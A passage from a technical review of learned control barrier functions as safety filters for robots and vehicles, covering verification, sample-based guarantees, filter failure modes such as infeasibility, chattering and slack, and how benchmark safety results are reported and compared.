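No method has eliminated the growth in verification computation with the number of state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, which uses a similar splitting method, notes that formal verification can eventually become intractable as dimension rises. General verification tools are also available, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one for control problems.

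### Putting counterexamples back into training

A counterexample is useful training data because it marks a place where the barrier is wrong. Fossil and many other tools therefore train h on samples, run the verifier, add any counterexample to the samples and train again. The loop ends when the verifier proves the barrier valid, which may never happen because each round of training can create new violations elsewhere.

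*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that training needs only samples of the dynamics, but verification uses full knowledge of the model. A fixed log makes both steps difficult. Suppose the verifier returns a counterexample 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, but the logged drivers never braked harder than 2.5 m/s². To correct h there, the engineer needs data on hard braking, which a surrogate model can only extrapolate from gentler braking. Driving the car to that state would provide the data, but counterexamples often lie near the boundary of C, where a test could end in a crash.

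The engineer can always label the counterexample negative. This shrinks C, and the states just before the counterexample may then fail because they lead into the new negative region. If the engineer trusts only the recorded braking, the boundary moves back to 80 m, the distance the drivers needed at 20 m/s.

### A proof about a surrogate

A verifier can also check a barrier against a surrogate model of the dynamics. The linear-bound method accepts neural networks for f and g. The proof is then about the surrogate, and it applies to the real machine only if the two agree closely enough.

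In the earlier example of a slippery road, the surrogate predicts braking of 5 m/s², but the tyres deliver only 3 m/s². A verifier would correctly prove that h = d − v²/10 is a valid barrier for the surrogate. A real car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, has h = 0 and hits the wall at 12.6 m/s despite braking fully. More splitting or a more precise solver would not reveal the surrogate's error.

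The proof applies to the real system if the engineer can bound the surrogate's error throughout C and verifies Lindemann and colleagues' robust condition instead of the ordinary one. Here the bound would have to allow for brakes that deliver 40% less than commanded, and h would then correctly fail the check. The log alone cannot supply such a bound, because nobody in it braked hard enough to reveal the shortfall.

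*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* derives a model from a single, sufficiently varied trajectory and then runs a satisfiability solver on that model. The method needs no model in advance, but it is still limited by how the solver scales, and its proof depends on the assumptions linking the trajectory to the model.

For barriers trained on images, even specifying what to verify is harder. The verifier could check every latent vector in some region, but many of these may not correspond to any real image, and the failure set is usually defined by another trained network.

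### Testing random states

If exact verification is too slow, an engineer can draw N independent states from some distribution and test the barrier conditions at each one. Suppose a share p or more of the states in that distribution violate the conditions. The chance that one random state passes is then at most 1 − p, so the chance that all N pass is at most (1 − p)^N. If N is large enough that

(1 − p)^N ≤ δ,

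and all N states pass, the engineer can say with confidence 1 − δ that the violating share is below p. For p = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶,

N ≥ ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.999) = 13,808.6,

so 13,809 states are enough. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, whereas the ε-net argument needed tens of billions of samples in six dimensions. Confidence is cheap: reducing δ to 10⁻¹² only doubles N. Precision costs more, because reducing p to 0.0001 multiplies N by ten. An engineer who decides in advance to tolerate one violation needs about 16,700 states.

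The test states must be new, since training has already pushed h to pass at the training states. They must also be independent. A logger that records ten states a second collects 13,809 in 23 minutes, but consecutive states are nearly identical. Taking one random state from each of 13,809 separate runs would give independent samples.

Each test must also check whether an allowed control satisfies the barrier condition. With known dynamics, this is a small calculation. With only a log, the engineer can test the recorded control, and a pass shows that such a control exists if the measured change in h is accurate.

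### Guarantees from the data used for fitting

Sampled convex programs give a similar guarantee for the states used in the fit. Their theory is called the scenario approach. If the program has a unique solution and k unknowns, a theorem by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti replaces (1 − p)^N with

Σ (from i = 0 to k − 1) of (N choose i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ δ.

With one unknown, this formula reduces to the one for held-out states. Robey and colleagues' ring-shaped barrier has 200 unknowns, so the same p and δ would require about 275,000 independent samples. Each extra unknown gives the fit more freedom to meet the barrier conditions at the samples without meeting them at nearby states.

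Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a convex second step to learn certificates for stochastic systems. It first trains the network in the ordinary way, then recomputes the last layer with a linear program over sampled states. Even with the resulting guarantee, the conditions may fail on a small set of states. The paper recommends the method for high-dimensional systems, where a small chance of violation may be acceptable.

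Other bounds concern whole trajectories. In 2020 Nicholas Boffi and colleagues bounded the probability that a certificate learned from trajectories fails to certify a new one. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) and *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) use compression to derive such bounds for neural certificates. If the algorithm would produce the same network from only k of the N trajectories, the other N − k act much like a held-out test set, but the bound includes a penalty because the algorithm chose which k to use.

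Under a standard version of the bound, with 1,000 trajectories, of which k = 10 determine the network, and δ = 10⁻⁶, the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate is below about 7.3%. Without the penalty, using 1,000 fresh trajectories that all pass, it would be below 1.4%. An algorithm can find a small k by starting with a few trajectories and, after each round, adding one that violates the certificate. This counterexample loop works with a fixed log because every counterexample comes from it.

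### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues used to set a threshold, can also estimate from held-out states how wrong a learned barrier is. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) uses it to find an upper bound on the error of a learned value function, then subtracts that bound from the function everywhere. A state whose value is still positive after the subtraction is unsafe with a probability below a chosen level. MS, Dsouza and Prakash (*CPED-NCBFs*, 2025) apply conformal prediction to barriers learned from expert demonstrations and test it on point-mass and unicycle models. They argue that exact verifiers often rely on loose, conservative bounds.

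A single shift for all states can be too small in some states and too large in others. For example, a learned barrier of h = d − v²/12 is based on stronger brakes than the car has, and its error is v²/60. If speeds in the held-out set are spread evenly from 0 to 20 m/s, 95% of the errors are below 6.0 m. Subtracting 6.0 m from h moves the boundary at 20 m/s from 33.3 to 39.3 m, which is still short of the true 40 m. At 5 m/s it moves the boundary from 2.1 to 8.1 m, although 2.5 m is enough.

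The shift also leaves the gradient unchanged. Even under full braking, h still falls at a rate of v/6, so no allowed control satisfies the derivative condition at the new boundary. Most states in the shifted set are recoverable, but the car cannot stay in the set. A conformal guarantee about the value of h therefore does not ensure that C is forward invariant.

### Rare states that every trajectory crosses

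Even if less than 0.1% of states violate the condition, those states can be the ones that matter. Suppose an engineer tests the car by drawing states evenly from C, with distances up to 200 m and speeds up to 20 m/s. Every car that leaves C has to cross the strip where it is within 1 cm of its stopping distance, but this strip contains only about 0.005% of the states. If the derivative condition failed throughout the strip and nowhere else, there would be about a 48% chance that none of the 13,809 samples fell in it. Sampling the boundary separately reduces this problem, though the test can still miss a small part of the boundary where the condition fails.

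The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If they came from a log, the guarantee no longer holds once the filter changes how often the machine visits each state. If the filtered machine visits some states up to 100 times as often as the log did, a violating share of 0.1% can become 10%. The engineer can draw new samples from filtered runs, but has to repeat the test after changing the barrier or the nominal controller. Even when the distribution is right, a share of 0.1% allows an average of one violating state every 100 seconds at ten control steps a second.

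### The methods compared

The scales below come from different computers and benchmarks, except for the sample counts, which follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Knowledge needed | Statement obtained | Reported scale or sample count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability solver | Formulas for the dynamics and failure set, usually a fixed controller | No counterexample in the region; a reported one may be a false alarm with dReal | Two layers of 64 tanh neurons in 11 to 30 minutes |
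| Mixed-integer program | The same, with a ReLU barrier | The condition holds, apart from the problem at kinks | Poor scaling with network size, according to Vertovec and colleagues |
| Piecewise analysis (Zhang and colleagues) | Dynamics, failure set and control limits | Some controller keeps the machine in C, if the solver finds the global optima | Six state variables, three layers of 32 neurons, 3.9 hours |
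| Linear bounds with splitting (Vertovec and colleagues) | Dynamics or bounds on them, failure set and control limits | The conditions hold throughout the region | Two to four state variables; up to 128, 256 and 128 neurons; 2 seconds to 36 minutes |
| Held-out states | Independent new states and a way to test each one | Violating share below p, with confidence 1 − δ | 13,809 states for p = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶ |
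| Sampled convex program | Independent states and a convex fit | The same statement for the fitted barrier | About 275,000 states for 200 unknowns |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out states and a measure of the error at each | Error below a bound for most new states | Point-mass and unicycle models in *CPED-NCBFs* |
| Compression bound | Independent trajectories | A new trajectory from the same source probably satisfies the certificate | Below 7.3% violations with 1,000 trajectories, 10 of them decisive |

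## Running the barrier as a filter and measuring its safety

Verification checks a barrier at single states or over regions. When the machine runs, the safety filter also has to find a control at every step, and it can fail even where h has the correct sign. The filter reads the state x, takes the control u_nom from the nominal controller and solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U,
subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −α(h).

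This is a quadratic program, because the cost is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear. With one constraint and no limits on u, the solution has a simple formula. Let b = ∇h·g be the effect of the control on h, and let

r = −α(h) − ∇h·(f + gu_nom)

be the amount by which the nominal control falls short of the derivative condition. If r ≤ 0, the filter returns u_nom unchanged. Otherwise it returns

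u = u_nom + r bᵀ/‖b‖².

The correction points along b because, among control changes of the same size, one in that direction raises h the most. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives the formula from the program's optimality conditions, and *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) extends it to any number of barrier constraints. Limits on u complicate the problem, mainly because the program may then have no solution. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a fast method for programs with these limits. On 2,560 random problems, the method identified all 640 that had no solution.

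### Half a metre at the boundary

Take the braking car at 10 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s² and α(h) = h. Then h = d − 10, and under braking u

dh/dt = −10 + 2u,

so b = 2. At 12 m from the wall, h = 2 and the condition is −10 + 2u ≥ −2. A nominal control of zero falls short by 8, and the filter adds 8/2 = 4. In terms of acceleration, it changes 0 to −4 m/s². At 9.5 m, h = −0.5 and the condition asks for −5.25 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so the program has no solution. Changing the rate function does not help. Full braking only holds h constant, while every rate function requires a negative h to rise.

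A boundary misplaced by half a metre can cause the same failure. If the learned barrier is h = d − v²/10 − 0.5, a car 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s has h = −0.5, and the filter finds no solution even though full braking would stop the car just in time.

An error of half a metre in the other direction is more dangerous and harder to notice. With h = d − v²/10 + 0.5, a car at 9.5 m has h = 0, and full braking satisfies the condition at every step from then on, but the car still hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. The boundary can therefore be in the wrong place even when the log contains no infeasible steps.

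The software also needs a rule for steps where the program has no solution. In their locomotion tests, Tabbara and Sibai applied the allowed control closest to satisfying the condition, which for the car means full braking. They do not report how often this happened. In the navigation task with known positions, they solved the program without speed limits and then rescaled every control to the top speed of 3 units per second. This can undo the correction. If the filter allows the robot to approach the obstacle at 0.5 units per second, rescaling raises that speed to 3.

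### Retuning the rate function

When a filter is infeasible or overcautious, engineers often change α. *BR-MPPI* (2025) notes that they usually tune it offline or online, because barriers with the desired behaviour are hard to find. With α(h) = κh and a valid barrier, a small κ makes the car brake early and gently, and a large κ makes it brake late and hard.

If the barrier is invalid, retuning may only delay the failure. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) shows this for a barrier built from distance alone and recommends first checking whether any allowed control can keep the system in the safe set. The braking car gives a simple version. Replace h by h₁ = κd − v, which ignores the strength of the brakes. With the same κ in the rate function, the derivative condition becomes

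u ≥ 2κv − κ²d.

At 12 m and 10 m/s, κ = 1 requires 8 m/s² of braking, which exceeds the car's limit of 5 m/s², so the program has no solution. Raising κ to 2 makes it feasible, and the filter lets the car coast until it is 10 m from the wall. The filter then starts to brake, but less than 0.2 seconds later the required braking exceeds the limit again. The car is now 8.2 m from the wall and needs 9.0 m to stop. It could still have stopped from 12 m, even though the program had no solution there, but raising κ delayed braking until a crash was unavoidable.

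*Learned Control Barrier Function For Reactive Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Vo, 2026) trains a network to set α from recent LiDAR scans. A wheeled robot navigated narrow passages better with this network than with fixed settings. The network reduces hand tuning, but it can set α poorly in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Long intervals between controls

The invariance theorem assumes that the controller updates continuously, but a real filter holds each control for some interval T. For the car, dh/dt never falls while a control is held, because the car does not speed up. After one interval, h is therefore at least (1 − κT) times its starting value, and the car stays in C if κT ≤ 1.

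This fails with κ = 5 and T = 0.3 s. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the filter lets the car coast, and at the next step the car is 9 m from the wall and can no longer stop. In the log, h goes from positive to negative between two steps, even though the program at the first step had a solution. A shorter interval or a smaller κ prevents this, but a shorter interval requires more computation and a smaller κ makes the car brake earlier.

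### When the control has no effect on h

If b = 0, no control can change dh/dt at that moment, so either every control satisfies the condition, as with a valid barrier, or none does. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the program stays feasible even though b = 0 along a whole line. While the state is on that line, the filter passes any nominal control unchanged.

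Suppose a cart with position p and speed v must keep p² + v² ≤ 1, and its control is the acceleration u. The function h = 1 − p² − v² is a valid barrier because u = −p holds it constant. Its derivative is −2v(p + u), so the control has no effect when v = 0. The nominal controller always commands −1, α(h) = h, and the filter acts every 0.1 s:

| Time (s) | p | v | h | Control applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
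| 0 | −1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.005 | −0.100 | −0.020 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | −1.009 | 0.011 | −0.019 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | −1.013 | −0.089 | −0.035 | 1.21 |

This rapid switching is called chattering. It wears out motors, and here it also drives the cart farther outside C.

*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the same behaviour on a small quadrotor that had to avoid hitting the floor. The nominal thrust was 5% below the thrust needed to hover. The filtered thrust swung between 14% below and 37% above that level, and the quadrotor left the safe set. In simulation, the thrust chattered and the quadrotor left the safe set even with time steps of one millisecond.

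Inactive states are common. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) show in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* that if g is constant, C is closed and bounded, and ∇h is nonzero on the boundary of C, then every level set of h inside C contains inactive states. For the cart, each level set is a closed curve with a leftmost point. The gradient there points along the position axis, but the control acts only on the speed, so it has no immediate effect on h.

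One remedy is to add a term to the filter's cost that pulls the control towards a backup controller, known to be safe, as ‖b‖ shrinks. Brunke and colleagues tested this on the quadrotor with hovering as the backup. The swings in thrust shrank to between 0.2% below and 2% above the hovering thrust, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set. However, someone has to design the backup, and it has to lead the machine away from the inactive states, or the filter will keep using it indefinitely. Brunke and colleagues also tried replacing the barrier with five linear ones that the control always affects. This stopped the chattering but excluded a large part of the original safe set.

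Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig instead use two curved barriers whose inactive states do not coincide, so at least one of them always constrains the control. They also derive a longest allowed interval between controls, which requires shrinking the safe set slightly. In a simulation with 10,000 steps per second, lowering the two barriers by 0.0002 and 0.0007 was enough. At 100 steps per second, the program had no solutions with the shrunken sets. With the original sets, the filter still worked well at that rate, but the guarantee no longer applied.

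A filter can also stop the machine from finishing its task. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) shows simulated systems that settle permanently beside an obstacle, where the filter's correction cancels the nominal control. These runs count as successes if the only measure is collisions.

### What a slack variable hides

Many filters add a slack variable δ so that the program always has a solution:

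minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² + λδ²,
subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h) + δ ≥ 0.

The penalty λ has to be large, because otherwise the slack weakens the filter even where a correct solution exists. At 12 m the car needs 4 m/s² of braking, but with λ = 1 the filter brakes at only 3.2 m/s² and covers the rest of the constraint with slack δ = 1.6. With λ = 100, it brakes at 3.99 m/s². At 9.5 m, the filter with λ = 1 brakes at 4.2 m/s², which is less than the full brakes can provide.

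The program reports success in all these cases, so engineers need to log the slack δ at every step. Tayal and colleagues report a near-zero slack but give no figures. Vamsi and colleagues report that their program was feasible at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. Their slack relaxes only the barrier constraints, so a feasible step always satisfies the actuator limits but may violate the barrier condition.

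*A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024) multiplies the slack by h, which is zero at the boundary, so the slack cannot relax the safety constraint there. This keeps the system in the safe set if a suitable control exists at the boundary, but a learned barrier does not guarantee that one does.

### The benchmarks and their idea of safe

Safety Gymnasium's velocity tasks reward a simulated robot for moving forward and assign a cost of 1 to every time step above a speed limit. The limits range from 0.2282 for Swimmer to 3.2096 for Half-Cheetah. Researchers who learn from logs usually train on DSRL, a public collection of recorded runs that comes with implementations of several offline reinforcement-learning methods.

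Papers often report a normalised cost, which is the total cost of a run divided by a threshold. Tabbara and Sibai use a threshold of 20 and count a value below 1 as safe, so a "safe" run may contain up to 19 violations. In Swimmer, their barrier CCBF had an average normalised cost of 0.94 with the controller cloned from all runs, or about 19 steps above the limit per run. The average can also be below 1 when a rare run is very unsafe. If 19 runs have no violations and the twentieth spends 300 steps above the limit, the average is 0.75.

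Comparing costs across papers requires knowing whether they are normalised. Tayal and colleagues report rewards in the hundreds, so their costs are probably not normalised either. Their highest listed cost, 0.27 for Hopper, would then mean about one violation in four runs, rather than five per run on the normalised scale.

### What clean runs prove

The formula for held-out states also applies to whole runs. If n independent runs are all clean, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

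p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs, none failed | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Tabbara and Sibai tested each controller in 500 runs for navigation with known positions but in only 50 for navigation from images. In the image-based runs, with the controller cloned from all training runs, CCBF had no collisions and the plain neural barrier had three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the controller cloned from only the safe training runs, CCBF had none and the plain barrier had eight, which is much stronger evidence that CCBF reduces collisions.

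As with held-out states, the bound holds only for the barrier, nominal controller and starting states tested. In Tayal and colleagues' results, the safety rate varied with the starting states. V-OCBF was safe in 98.3% of the test episodes, but from only 92.6% of starts drawn evenly from the whole state space. No filter could have reached 97% on those starts, because the obstacle alone fills 3% of the space.

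They also tested robustness by adding random noise of up to 20% of the control range to the filtered control. The share of safe episodes fell by only 0.3 percentage points for V-OCBF and 0.2 for Robey and colleagues' barrier. They take this as evidence that the filters tolerate errors in the learned dynamics. But noise that averages zero largely cancels out over steps of 0.01 s, whereas weak brakes or a slippery road cause errors in the same direction at every step.

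### Two papers that disagree

iDBF, which labels the results of unlikely actions as unsafe, does badly in the paper that introduces CCBF but nearly matches CCBF in the V-OCBF paper. Even if each safety rate in the V-OCBF paper comes from 2,500 episodes, the gap of 0.7 percentage points is only about one standard error.

The nominal controllers explain part of the disagreement. Tayal and colleagues used only behaviour cloning for theirs. In Tabbara and Sibai's navigation task with known positions, iDBF collided in every episode when it filtered the goal-seeking controller, but in only 3.4% of episodes when it filtered the controller cloned from all runs. Counting only safe episodes with that clone would have given iDBF 96.6% and CCBF 100%, and would have left out that iDBF reached the goal in fewer than one episode in ten.

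The data also differ. Tayal and colleagues recorded uniformly random steering, so a cloned policy should assign roughly equal probability to every turn rate. With thresholds as low as those Tabbara and Sibai used for navigation, iDBF would label almost nothing as unfamiliar and work like an ordinary neural barrier, which may be why it scored only 0.4 points higher than one.

Both papers also had to train iDBF themselves. Tabbara and Sibai gave all three barriers the same network size and general settings, although they found that iDBF often needed retuning. In Hopper, a larger network cut iDBF's average cost from 2.00 to 0.77 at one threshold, but the main comparison used the smaller network. In Swimmer, the larger network made iDBF worse at two of the three thresholds. Tayal and colleagues trained the rival barriers with the network sizes they had chosen for V-OCBF and list no settings specific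 to iDBF or CCBF.

On Safety Gymnasium, the two versions of iDBF fail in opposite ways. Tayal and colleagues found it so restrictive that it hurt task performance. In Tabbara and Sibai's Hopper tests, it raised the average reward from 0.29 to 0.35 and tripled the safety cost. If the logs were similar, the implementations or settings probably differed considerably. Since each paper ranks its own method first, neither is good evidence of how iDBF and CCBF compare in general. A fairer test would give every method the same tuning budget, try several nominal controllers with each, and include the original code where it exists.

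### What a report should state

A single safety percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a learned filter. The following quantities are easy to record in simulation, but a good value for any one of them doesn't prove that the filter works well.

| Quantity | What to report | How a good value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Runs with at least one, violating steps per run, and the numbers of runs and trained barriers | The runs may never have come near danger |
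| Interventions | Share of steps on which the filter changed the control, and by how much | A barrier that is positive everywhere never intervenes |
| Infeasible steps | How many there were, which control the software applied, and the largest slack | A boundary too close to the failure set can leave every step feasible |
| Size of the certified set | Share of a stated region where h ≥ 0, and how much of that is recoverable if a grid can show it | A large C may contain unrecoverable states |
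| Starts near the boundary | Separate results for starts with small h | If h is wrong, the real boundary lies elsewhere |

The last row can change the conclusion of an otherwise convincing test. If only one start in 50 lies near the boundary, only ten of 500 clean runs test the filter there, and those ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% near the boundary. Engineers can avoid this by starting more runs near the boundary, including some just outside C, where a filter that relies on a misplaced boundary is most likely to fail.
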